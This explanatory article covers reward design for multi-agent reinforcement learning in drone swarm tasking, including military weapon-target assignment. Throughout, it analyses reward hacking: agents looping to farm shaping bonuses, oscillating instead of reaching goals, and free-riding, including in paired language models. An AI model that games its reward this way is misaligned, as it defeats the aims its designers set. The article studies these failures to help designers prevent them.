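# Reward Design for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Drone Swarm Tasking, and How Agents Exploit Rewards

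## From written mission weights to a trained policy

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that carry out one mission together. Task allocation means deciding which aircraft does which task, and when. Traditionally, planners write down what each task is worth, and an optimization program searches for the assignment with the highest total. A newer approach uses reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which software improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical signal called reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the case where several aircraft learn in the same environment. Reward design means choosing the reward signal. It matters because the reward is the only description of the mission's aims that the training process uses.

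### Allocation with written weights

A mission weight is a number, written down before the mission, that fixes how much one objective counts against another. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical formula for weapon-target assignment, a much-studied military form of task allocation. The formula multiplies each target's priority weight by the probability that the target survives, adds up the results and adds the cost of the weapons used. The program looks for the assignment that minimizes this total. Anyone can read the weights in the formula, and an edited weight takes effect the next time the program runs.

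A smaller case without weapons shows the mechanism. Two drones must report on two sites. Site A is worth 3 and site B is worth 1, and each site counts only once, even if both drones report on it. As a team, the drones score 3 if both go to A, 1 if both go to B, and 4 if they split up. An explicit optimizer therefore sends one drone to each site.

The optimizer can find this assignment without listing every combination. The first drone adds 3 by going to A. A second drone would then add nothing at A but 1 at B, so it goes to B. This greedy procedure uses marginal returns, the gain from each further assignment, and does not need a central computer. In the algorithm of Mammadov and colleagues, each vehicle computes bids from its marginal returns, and the vehicles pass bids to their neighbors until they agree on one assignment.

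While both drones are flying, the weights 3 and 1 don't affect the plan, since any two positive weights would send one drone to each site. They matter when one drone drops out and the other has time for only one site. The remaining drone then goes to A, or to B if the commander has since changed the weights to 1 and 3.

Quantities measured in different units need a common scale before they can be added. *AirFed* (2025), a study of drones that process computing tasks for users on the ground, scores performance as a weighted sum of completion time and energy use. It first rescales both to a range from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values seen during training. The effect of a weight therefore depends on the range of the original values. If the energy range doubles, each unit of energy counts half as much under the same weight.

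### The parts of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever acts, here usually one drone. At each step of a simulation, it receives an observation, such as its own position and those of the sites, and takes an action, such as moving one cell north. The simulator then returns a number, the reward for that step. The policy is the trained rule that maps observations to actions, and in the systems discussed here it is a neural network.

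Training does not maximize the reward of any single step. It maximizes the return, the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the mission from start to finish), with later rewards counting less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

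A new policy acts more or less at random. In a common family of methods, the simulator runs many episodes, and the training program compares the return that followed each action with the return it had estimated for that situation. It then adjusts the network to make actions that did better than estimated more likely, and repeats this over millions of steps. Nobody writes a rule that sends one drone to each site. In *Learning to Lead Themselves*, Kamthan (2025) trained simulated drones to spread out over separate targets, a task close to the two-site example, and describes the coordination as learned rather than hardcoded. The team's reward rose and the drones moved apart, though Kamthan presents the study as a lightweight baseline on a stylized task.

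To turn the two-site example into a learning problem, a designer can give a reward of 3 when the first report on A arrives and 1 when the first report on B arrives. Without discounting, the return equals the old score and the best policy earns 4. With discounting, the weights alone no longer determine the priorities. Suppose one drone remains with time for only one site, and A is 15 steps away and B is 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for A is worth 3 × 0.99¹⁵, or about 2.58, and the reward for B about 0.98. With a factor of 0.9, A is worth about 0.62 and B 0.81, so the best policy sends the drone to B, even though A still has three times the weight.

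*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) compares two studies of a clutch controller that had to be both fast and smooth. The first combined both aims into one discounted reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several explicit ways of combining the aims, and some of the resulting policies were better.

### Partial observation and central training

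A drone in flight usually sees only part of the situation, which is called partial observation. In the standard model of cooperative learning, described in Amato's *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), each agent chooses its actions from its own history of observations and actions, and the team receives one joint reward. The number of possible policies grows very fast under these conditions. By Amato's rough count, a drone with five possible moves and two possible observations per step has 5⁸, or 390,625, policies for a three-step mission. Together, two such drones have the square of that number, about 153 billion.

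Partial observation also makes the two-site example harder. Suppose both drones start from the same point, run the same policy and cannot see each other. A deterministic policy sends both to the same site, so it scores at most 3. A stochastic policy does best by choosing A with probability 3/4, which gives an average score of 3.25. The drones can score the full 4 if something distinguishes them, such as an identifying number in each one's observation.

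*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes central training with separate execution as the dominant approach to cooperative multi-agent learning. Training typically takes place in a simulator, where the software can use information that no single drone will have in flight, including the full state of the mission and the other drones' observations and policies. Many methods add a critic, a second network that uses this information to estimate how good the team's situation is. The training program can then judge each drone's actions against that estimate. The critic is used only during training.

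One reason for central training is that the drones all learn at once. Each drone's surroundings change as the others' policies change, so what it learns early in training may be wrong later. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) uses central training in simulated air combat for this reason. In that work, all aircraft of one type also share the same policies, so each policy learns from the experience of every aircraft that uses it. A joint reward still leaves the problem of working out which drone earned it. Difference rewards are one attempt to solve this. They compare the team's result with what it would have been without a given drone.

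### Why designers turn to learning

The most common reason for training a policy is speed. Weapon-target assignment is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, and Mammadov and colleagues note that the running time of exact solvers grows exponentially with problem size. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) puts the time available for a typical problem of this kind at a few seconds. A trained policy does most of its computing before the flight, and in flight it only has to pass the current observation through a network.

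Among these studies, *On-board Mission Replanning for Adaptive Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Kwan, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) gives the best measurement of the gain. The team, from the Alan Turing Institute in London working with the British defence laboratory Dstl, trained a planner that reassigns tasks among drones mid-mission, for example after one is lost. The reward was the negative of the longest mission time of any drone in the team. In 300 small test missions, 89% of the plans came within 10% of the optimum, on a scale where 0 is the best possible plan and 100% is the median of all possible plans. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the planner ran 85 to 370 times faster than a strong conventional solver, in one case taking 0.007 seconds instead of 2.7. A single version trained on one to six drones and one to six tasks produced missions about 7% longer than the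 solver's.

The second reason is that situations change. Rubio, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Task and Path Planning for Heterogeneous Robotic Teams using Multi-Agent PPO*, trained three simulated robots with different skills to visit targets on a grid, with planetary exploration in mind. When five more targets appeared during a run, a policy trained on five finished all ten in 84% of trials. The third reason is that a central controller has to choose among all combinations of the vehicles' actions, and the number of combinations multiplies with each vehicle added, whereas under separate execution each drone chooses only its own action.

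Greedy and auction methods are also fast, and they keep the weights visible. A solver that needs 2.7 seconds may be fast enough for occasional replanning. Learning moves much of the computation to training. Rubio and colleagues had to train separate policies for five, six and seven targets because their network took a fixed number of inputs, and success fell from 99% to 91% as the number of targets rose. *Flying by Inference* (2026) observes that learned swarm methods can handle large, complicated situations but usually need a great deal of training data and careful reward shaping, and that how well they carry over to unfamiliar missions is still an open question.

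### Sparse and shaped rewards

The obvious reward for the two-site example is a sparse reward, given only for the final result. It works poorly at the start of training, when the drones move at random. On a 32-by-32 grid with 128 steps per episode, like the one in the study by Rubio and colleagues, a randomly moving drone typically ends up only about ten cells from where it began, so many episodes would end without a single report. If every action in an episode leads to a return of zero, the returns provide no basis for making one action more likely than another.

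Designers respond with a shaped reward, which adds terms for intermediate behavior to speed up learning. Rubio and colleagues give each robot a small reward at every step, which is larger the closer the robot is to an unfinished target that matches one of its skills. In the two-site example, this term would reward a drone for flying toward A before it has reported anything. Their full reward has five more terms: a reward to the whole team for each finished target, a bonus for finishing all of them, and penalties for visiting a target without the right skill, for moving, and for taking time. A fixed constant multiplies each term.

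Shaping also caused problems. The penalties for movement and time discouraged the robots before they had found any target, and training could settle on standing still, which kept the penalties down. Rubio and colleagues therefore trained in two phases and applied those penalties only in the second. With more targets, the attraction terms overlapped and began to cancel each other, so the team had to retune them. The added terms can change which policy is best because they are part of the return that training maximizes. The exception is potential-based shaping, a form of added reward that provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

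Shaping is not always necessary. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained a policy to choose which incoming drones a set of defenses should engage first, with a reward of zero unless a drone struck a protected zone. Training took 80 million steps. Each episode had 50 attacking drones, so strikes provided frequent feedback for training. Two drones looking for two sites would not get such frequent feedback.

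### What moves when weights become rewards

In the same study, Palmas gave the three protected zones priority values of 2, 5 and 10, and penalized the policy for each strike by the zone's value times the drone's explosive power. The hand-written rule used for comparison also used these values to rank the incoming drones at every decision. Over 500 simulated attacks, average damage was 40.7% with the policy and 52.1% with the rule. The rule was a modest baseline, since it ranked drones by their distance from all the zones and ignored where they were heading.

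The rule and the trained policy also use the zone values differently. The rule's formula includes them, so changing a value alters its next decision. For the policy, the values appeared only in the reward and stayed constant throughout training, and the policy does not observe them. If an operator raised the value of the zone worth 2 to make it count most, the trained policy would behave as before.

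Engineers also end up making choices that belong to the decision-makers. In the usual workflow, as Hayes and colleagues describe it, engineers write a reward, train, look at the behavior, then adjust the reward and retrain until the result seems acceptable. They make assumptions about what the decision-makers prefer and guess how each change will affect behavior. Guessing is hard because outcomes may not change in proportion to the weights. In the paper's power system example, doubling the reward for output does not simply double the output.

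After training, Rubio and colleagues compared their policies with two sets of optimal plans, one for finishing quickly and one for moving as little as possible. The five-target policy reached 86% of the optimum for time and 92% for movement, and they concluded that their weights had favored saving effort over saving time. The two percentages have different baselines, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

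How strongly a reward weight affects behavior varies from case to case. In *Two-Timescale Trajectory Control, Task Reassignment and Resource Scheduling* (2026), another study of drones that process computing tasks, the ratio of the delay weight to the energy weight produced a clear trade-off: a low ratio saved energy but lengthened delays, and a high one favored short delays. *Cross-Region Cooperation of UAV Swarms Towards Air-Ground ISAC* (2026), on swarms that provide communication and sensing, varied a weight from 0 to 1 in a reward that balanced service quality against fairness between regions. With one of the comparison methods, quality peaked at a weight of 0.75 and fell at 1, but with the paper's own method, quality stayed between 79.4% and 80.6% and fairness barely changed. This small effect isn't necessarily a fault, because the two aims may hardly have conflicted, just as the weights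 3 and 1 make no difference while two drones can cover both sites. A planner using an explicit optimizer can check this by solving the problem again with other weights, but a learned policy normally needs another training run for each new setting.

Hayes and colleagues point out that when priorities change after deployment, an agent trained on a single combined reward also needs retraining or updating, unless its designers trained it for a range of preferences from the start. Kwan and colleagues built a planner that minimizes only mission time, and they would add aims such as completing more tasks or losing fewer drones mainly by changing the reward function. Training time varies, but their model took about an hour on one data-center processor. That is practical between missions but not while the drones are in the air, and the new policy would need fresh tests before anyone relied on it.

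## When added rewards change what is learned

Engineers who adjust a reward usually keep the mission reward and add a shaping term to it. If the mission reward at a step is R and the shaping term is F, the agent receives R + F, so a unit of F counts as much as a unit of R.

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for getting closer but not penalizing it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, which earned the reward repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell, whose 1999 paper contains the standard remedy for this problem, described a soccer-playing agent that was rewarded for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Mollinga and van Hoof (2020) warn in *An Autonomous Free Airspace En-route Controller using Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques* that added rewards can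 also produce unintended behavior in simulated air traffic control.

### A bonus worth more than the mission

The two drones from the earlier example show how this happens. Suppose the team now earns 4 once, at the step when it has reported on both sites, and the episode then ends. The discount factor is 0.95. To help the drones find site A, the designer draws a zone around it and adds a bonus of 0.5 for every entry into the zone. A drone can fly in, fly out and fly in again, which collects the bonus every second step. Each bonus counts 0.95², or 0.9025, times as much as the one before, so an endless loop is worth

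0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9025 + 0.5 × 0.9025² + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.9025) ≈ 5.13

Finishing is worth at most 4.5, the mission's 4 plus one entry bonus, and only if the team finishes in the same step as the entry. Looping earns more than 4.5 by the 21st entry, on step 41, so it can beat finishing even in a finite episode. The best policy under this reward keeps a drone at the edge of A's zone and never completes the mission, because completing it would end the entry bonuses.

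Whether a smaller bonus fixes the problem depends on how long the rest of the mission takes, which varies between episodes. With a bonus of 0.3 per entry, looping is worth 3.08 and finishing at once is worth 4.3. But if only one drone is left, and it needs ten more steps to reach B after reporting on A, discounting reduces the mission reward of 4 to 2.39. One entry bonus brings the total to 2.69, so looping earns more.

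### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of added reward avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s of the simulation a number Φ(s), called its potential. A state is a full description of the situation, including the positions of both drones, and states closer to success would normally get higher numbers. The added reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is

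F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

that is, the discount factor times the potential of the next state, minus the potential of the present one. Whatever potentials the designer chooses, a policy that is best with F is also best without it.

The proof is short in the version that Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, use. Over the first three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

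[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After n steps, this telescoping sum equals γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends, γⁿ shrinks toward zero and only −Φ(s₀) is left. That term depends on where the episode starts, not on what the agent does, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

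In the two-drone example, suppose the potential is 0.5 when a drone is in A's zone and 0 when it isn't. Entering the zone then gives a shaping reward of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. Leaving one step later gives −0.5, which discounts to −0.475, so each loop adds exactly zero however often the drone repeats it. If the drone hovers inside the zone instead, each step gives −0.025, and over an endless stay these discounted penalties add up to −0.475, which cancels the entry reward.

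The drone still gets a positive reward the first time it finds the zone, and this reward is what helps it learn. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that an agent with potential-based rewards behaves exactly like an agent that lacks them but uses the potentials as its initial estimates of how good each state is. The proof covers methods that keep a table of such estimates, and Devlin and Kudenko extended it to several agents learning at once. The potentials are in effect the designer's first guess at these estimates, and a single agent learns faster or slower depending on whether the guess is good or bad.

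Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) presents this result for game theorists and machine learning researchers. Other kinds can still be harmless in some environments, as the bonus of 0.3 was when the team could finish at once, but a designer who uses one has to check it against the particular mission.

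### Conditions that are easy to break

The cancellation works only if F uses the same discount factor as training. *SAT-MARL* (2020), an applied multi-agent study, shaped with a factor of 1 and learned with 0.95 in most of its experiments. In the two-drone example, with this mismatch, entering the zone would add 0.5 and leaving it would subtract 0.475 after discounting. Each loop would earn 0.025, and an endless loop 0.26. That is harmless next to a mission reward of 4, and *SAT-MARL* also judged the practical effect negligible in its case. But the gain from looping grows with the potential. At a potential of 10, each loop would earn 0.5, and the endless loop would again be worth 5.13.

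If an episode stops after n steps, the remainder γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish, and it depends on where the agent has ended up. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) therefore requires a potential of zero in every final state. For example, suppose a lone drone has ten steps to report on both sites, and the potential is 5 in A's zone. If the drone spends the last step inside the zone without having finished, it keeps 5 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 2.99. If it completes the mission at B on the tenth step, it ends outside the zone and gets 4 × 0.95⁹, or about 2.52, so waiting at A gives the higher return. With a final potential of zero, the waiting drone's shaping rewards cancel out, and finishing is better by 2.52.

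Devlin and Kudenko later studied potentials that change during learning in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, which *SAT-MARL* cites for the result that the guarantee still holds. The sum still telescopes as long as the number added on entering a state is the same number subtracted on leaving it. In their 2011 paper, Devlin and Kudenko argue that the same reasoning covers partial observation if the designer computes the potentials from what the agents observe, although all their own work in that paper assumes that agents see the full state.

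Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem is about the best policy, which training may not find. *SAT-MARL* notes this limitation of its own learning method, a kind of deep network that nobody had proved would reach the best policy.

### Several agents

When several agents each learn from their own reward, there may be no policy that is best for all of them. Researchers instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can raise its return by changing only its own policy.

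Devlin and Kudenko extend the theorem by holding the policies of all agents but one fixed, so that the remaining agent faces a single-agent problem. The telescoping sum shifts all of that agent's returns by the same amount, so a policy change that did not increase its return before still does not. Since this is true for each agent, the equilibria remain the same however many agents receive shaping rewards. Lu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different proof, and also show that any other form of shaping can change the equilibria in some environment. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the argument for a newer kind of potential.

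However, an equilibrium can be a poor outcome. Suppose each of the two drones has time for only one site, and the team still earns its reward of 4 only when it has reported on both. Flying to different sites is an equilibrium, but so is both drones staying at base, because neither can earn anything by flying alone. Potential-based shaping preserves both equilibria, and training may settle on either.

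Devlin and Kudenko measured this effect in a small two-agent game. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe outcome worth 9 or to a state in which each agent picks one of two actions. If the picks match, the agents earn 10. If they differ, the agents lose 10. The game has three equilibria, the safe outcome and the two ways of matching. They ran each setting 100 times for 100,000 episodes. Without shaping, the agents learned to match 72% of the time. With a potential that rose along the path to matching, they matched 100% of the time.

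A badly chosen potential, which rose toward the mismatch instead, reduced matching to 0%. It gave the agents 5 for reaching the choice and another 5 for mismatching, then subtracted 15 when they left the mismatched state. Mismatching was still a losing move, and the agents never settled on it. They converged on the safe outcome after 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for unshaped agents to converge, so faster convergence did not mean a better result.

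The researchers also tried plain bonuses, 10 for reaching the choice and 30 for the mismatched state, without subtracting them later. Mismatching was now worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 and matching was worth 20, so the agents learned to mismatch. A bad bonus can thus create an equilibrium that a drone team's original mission does not have, whereas a bad potential can steer the team to a worse equilibrium of that mission.

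The guarantee also requires that each agent's potential depend only on the state, not on what the other agents do. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the designer replaces each player's reward with the sum of both players' rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán thinks this may be the right engineering decision, but that designers should report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way of solving the original one.

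### Why most reward terms lack the guarantee

Most applied work adds weighted bonuses and penalties without putting them in potential form, partly because designers often want to change what the agents learn. In *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), at the US Naval Research Laboratory, trained a defender for a simulated game of capture the flag between two marine robots. They cite the potential form, but their printed formulas depend directly on distances and actions and do not take a difference between successive states, so the theorem does not cover them.

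One of the terms rewards the defender for stopping or holding its course and penalizes changes of speed or direction. Kliem and Dasgupta wanted the defender to save energy, which the game's scoring ignores. A potential could not have achieved this, since it leaves the best policy unchanged. Against the stronger of two opponents, the defender learned to wait almost motionless next to its flag and tag the attacker on its way out. It scored around 50 to 60% lower than with the other shaped rewards. Kliem and Dasgupta conclude that such a term can add an aim without significantly hurting play, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. They also found that other constants made the defender move more and score better, but use more energy.

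Weighted reward terms can also interfere with one another. When the defender received both a bonus for approaching the attacker and a penalty for approaching the edge of the field, the bonus often led it out of bounds, where it lost points. Raising the weight of the boundary penalty to about twice that of the bonus could fix this. The best constants also differed between the two opponents, so the researchers had to retune them for each.

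Another reason is that the theorem assumes there is a mission reward worth preserving. In many studies there isn't one, because the weighted sum of all the terms is the only statement of the aims. A movement penalty like the one Rubio and colleagues used depends on the action and reflects a real drawback of moving. It is meant to change the best policy, and turning it into a potential would remove that effect. Their attraction term, by contrast, was there to guide exploration. In principle, though, a robot could collect reward from it by waiting beside an unfinished target, so the rewards for finishing have to outweigh the reward for waiting. A potential based on distance would reward the robot for getting nearer and take that reward back when it moved away.

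Tuning does not always reveal such problems before they matter. Jeon, Heim and colleagues warn in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that naively designed rewards can conflict with the desired behavior and make a robot's performance erratic.

### Learning the shaping reward automatically

A designer can try to learn the reward from data instead of inventing bonuses or potentials. *ARMS* (Automatic Reward-shaping in Multi-agent Systems; Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces the original reward with the output of a neural network, which takes one agent's observation and action and returns a number.

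Training alternates between two phases. In one, the agents learn from the network's reward. In the other, the program draws pairs of recorded 16-step trajectories and checks which earned more of the original reward. If the network's rewards total x for the first trajectory and y for the second, the predicted probability that the first is better is eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ). The program then adjusts the network to make the observed ranking more probable. The agents therefore get a reward at every step, even when the original reward is rare.

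The telescoping proof does not apply here, because the method replaces the reward instead of adding to it. Abboud and Gal rely on a different result: the equilibria stay the same if the new reward ranks all trajectories in the same order as the old one and actions have no random effects. The second condition is a serious restriction, because wind, sensor errors and lost aircraft make the outcomes of real drone missions random. For example, suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4 under the original reward and 0, 1 and 4 under the replacement, which keeps their order. A drone can choose either the middle outcome for certain or an even chance of the best and worst outcomes. The gamble averages 2 under both rewards, so the drone should take the certain outcome under the original reward but gamble under the replacement.

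The ranking condition holds only approximately in practice because the network learns from a sample of short segments, some of which contain no reward. Abboud and Gal caution that shaping may change the learned policy.

They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles, where 8, 16 or 32 agents travel to assigned goals and receive a new goal on each arrival. An agent earned 0.01 for each waypoint it reached on its planned route. To make the reward sparse, the simulator delivered these rewards together, usually every 20 steps. The table gives the total original reward at the end of training for 16 agents that learned without a central critic. One of the comparisons is potential-based shaping by distance.

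| Steps between payments | No shaping | Potential-based | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |

ARMS had no advantage when the agents received each reward immediately. The potential-based reward helped little in any of these settings. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the best policy stays the same but not that agents will find it quickly.

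The totals, however, are a poor guide to whether the agents did their job. Abboud and Gal also measured throughput, the number of goals the whole group reached per step. With the exploration setting used for the table, which controls how much randomness training keeps in the agents' actions, 16 agents trained with ARMS reached 0.002 goals per step, or about one goal in every two 256-step episodes. The agents had learned to move back and forth and collect a waypoint reward half the time, much like the drone at the edge of A's zone.

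Abboud and Gal attribute this to a feedback loop. Agents that block one another produce repetitive trajectories, the network learns its rewards from those trajectories, and the agents then specialize further in the same behavior. The original reward contributed to the problem because agents received it for waypoints and got no separate reward for reaching a goal. Even a network that perfectly reproduced the original reward's ranking would have reproduced the incentive to oscillate.

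Raising the exploration setting from 0.023 to 0.35 increased throughput to 0.031 for 16 agents and from 0.010 to 0.118 for 32 agents, which is about 30 goals per episode, or roughly one per agent. On 50 unfamiliar maps, 32 agents trained with ARMS at the higher setting had 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 6.6 with the potential and 7.8 without shaping. The throughput figures cover only ARMS, so they don't show whether agents trained with the other two methods reached more or fewer goals.

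## Sharing credit among many agents

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agents earned a joint reward. The choice of reward can make this problem easier or harder.

### Team, individual and difference rewards

A team reward gives every agent the same number for the joint result. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) uses a team reward for reconnaissance drones, a weighted sum that includes a term for newly seen ground and a penalty for each pair of drones that fly too close together. A drone therefore loses reward when two others far away get too close to each other. An individual reward scores an agent on its own results. A difference reward gives an agent the team result minus what that result would have been without the agent.

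Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, mathematically define two properties that a designer can use to judge any of these rewards. A system is factored if an agent can never lower the team result by making a change that raises its own reward. Learnability measures how well an agent can detect the effect of its own actions on its reward. It compares how strongly the reward responds to the agent's own behavior with how strongly it responds to everyone else's.

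In the two-drone example, where A is worth 3 and B is worth 1, suppose one drone is already going to A. The other drone then earns the following:

| Reward | Going to A | Going to B |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, full value of the site | 3 | 1 |
| Individual, value split among the drones there | 1.5 | 1 |
| Team | 3 | 4 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 |

With the individual reward, both drones choose A and nobody visits B, although a visit would raise the team's total from 3 to 4. Splitting the value of a site doesn't help, because half of A is still worth more than all of B. The team reward and the difference reward both lead the second drone to choose B. A drone's better choice is always the same under these two rewards, because the amount the difference reward subtracts doesn't depend on the drone's own action.

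*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) draws the same distinction for robots that collect items. Rewards that count only a robot's own productive time and the time it loses to collisions generally do not match the swarm's interest, but the difference rewards derived from them do.

### Noise in large teams

With only two drones, a drone can easily detect its effect on the team reward. Suppose instead that ten such pairs work in separate areas and the team reward is the sum of their scores. Early in training the drones choose sites at random, so the other nine pairs make the team reward vary with a standard deviation of about 3.7. A drone whose partner is at A adds only 1 by choosing B, and it would have to try each site roughly 110 times before that gain was twice its standard error. With 100 pairs it would need about 1,200 tries of each site. When its partner is at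 A, the drone's difference reward is always 0 at A and 1 at B, because the scores of the other pairs cancel.

When agents train on a shared return, the variance of each agent's learning signal generally grows in proportion to the number of agents, so the amount of training data has to grow with it (Yang and Liu, 2026, *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*).

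Wolpert and colleagues compared the rewards in a simulation where 168 agents each picked one night a week to visit a bar. A night with x visitors was worth x·e^(−x/6) to the group, which is highest at six visitors. When each agent received an equal share of its night's value, that share was e^(−x/6), so every agent preferred the emptiest night. The agents spread out evenly, about 24 per night, and overcrowded all seven nights. Rewards can therefore add up exactly to the group's total, as these shares did, and still work against the group.

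In a typical run after 2,000 weeks, equal shares gave a weekly total of 3.25, the team reward 6.01 and the difference reward 13.05. With the difference reward, six agents attended on each of six nights and the other 132 crowded into the seventh. This served the group well because a seventh visitor would slightly lower the value of a night that already has six. Agents with the team reward eventually found the optimum too, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as those with the difference reward.

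Valianti, Malialis and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in a setting much closer to the two-drone example. Two or four simulated drones search a 50-by-50-meter area for two intruding drones and try to keep them in view. The team reward at each step is the number of intruders that at least one searcher can see. A searcher's difference reward subtracts the number that the others would see without it, so a drone that watches an intruder already in a teammate's view earns 0. Over 20 runs, the searchers learned faster and ended with better results under the difference reward than under the team reward, and the advantage was clearer with four drones than with two. Searchers trained with the difference reward scored about 0.9, where 1 is the best possible result for a planner that knows the intruders'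 paths in advance.

### Lazy agents

Under a shared reward, an agent can also learn to do almost nothing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call this the lazy agent problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. Their example is a two-player soccer team whose reward is the number of goals. If one player becomes the better scorer, the weaker player's shots lead to worse results on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot.

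The same thing can happen to the two drones. Suppose one drone reliably reports on A while the other is still unskilled. When the unskilled drone flies, it has a 10% chance of finding B, which adds 1 point, and a 10% chance of getting in its teammate's way, which loses the team the 3 points for A. Flying changes the team's score by −0.2 on average, so the drone learns to stay at base, where it never gets better at finding B. A difference reward wouldn't fix this. It correctly measures the drone's current contribution, so it would also give −0.2 on average for flying and 0 for staying, and the drone still wouldn't get the practice it needs.

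*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) also reports free-riding across many standard tests of cooperative learning. It proposes training agents to be cautious about what their partners might do, because an agent that leaves the effort to its partner loses a great deal if the partner changes its behavior. The paper proves that free-riding decreases as this caution increases.

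*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) also measured laziness in pairs of language models, in which one model planned and the other carried out the reasoning. The researchers suppressed attention to individual steps and recorded how much the later reasoning changed. After joint training, the reasoning model's steps had much less influence than the planner's and were often blank.

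### What the counterfactual costs

A difference reward depends on what the result would have been without the agent, which nobody observes. Valianti and colleagues could calculate this with little extra computation, because their program only had to recount the intruders with one searcher left out. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) explains that each agent's difference reward generally needs its own extra simulation. A team of ten drones would need ten at every step. This is impossible where a program cannot return to an earlier moment and change one action, as in the real world.

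The designer also has to decide what "without the agent" means. The drone could stay at base, hover where it is or keep its course, and each default gives a different reward. Wolpert and colleagues removed the agent's own actions and left the other agents' unchanged. This avoids running a new simulation, but it ignores how the others would have reacted.

*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (Tumer and Wolpert) uses the agent's average action for comparison instead of a fixed default. In the test, up to 1,000 agents each decided whether to include one faulty sensor in a group, with the goal of making the group's errors cancel out. Agents with the team reward had trouble learning. As the number of agents grew, only the average-action version improved faster than random choice did, and with 1,000 agents it did up to 20 times better than a simple search.

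### Counterfactual baselines

Foerster and colleagues applied the average-action idea to neural networks in counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which needs neither extra simulations nor a default action. A central critic learns to estimate the team's return for any combination of actions. To calculate one drone's credit, the training program holds the other drones' actions fixed and gets the critic's estimate for each action the drone could have chosen. It averages these estimates, weighting each by the probability that the drone's policy gives that action, and subtracts this baseline from the estimate for the action the drone actually took.

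Suppose the other drone is at A, and this drone's policy chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. If the critic is accurate, it estimates 3 for A and 4 for B, so the baseline is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2. Choosing A gets a credit of −0.2 and choosing B gets 0.8, so training makes B more likely. The credits average to zero under the policy, and the baseline reduces noise without biasing the policy's updates.

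COMA's critic takes the other drones' moves as inputs, so it needs only one output for each move available to the drone it is evaluating. With ten drones and five moves each, that is five outputs, while a network with one output for every combination of moves would need almost 9.8 million.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft. Each agent controlled one unit and had a limited field of view. All units received the same reward for damage, kills and victory. The table gives win percentages averaged over 35 training runs.

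| Units per side | Hand-written rule | Separate critics, better of two versions | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

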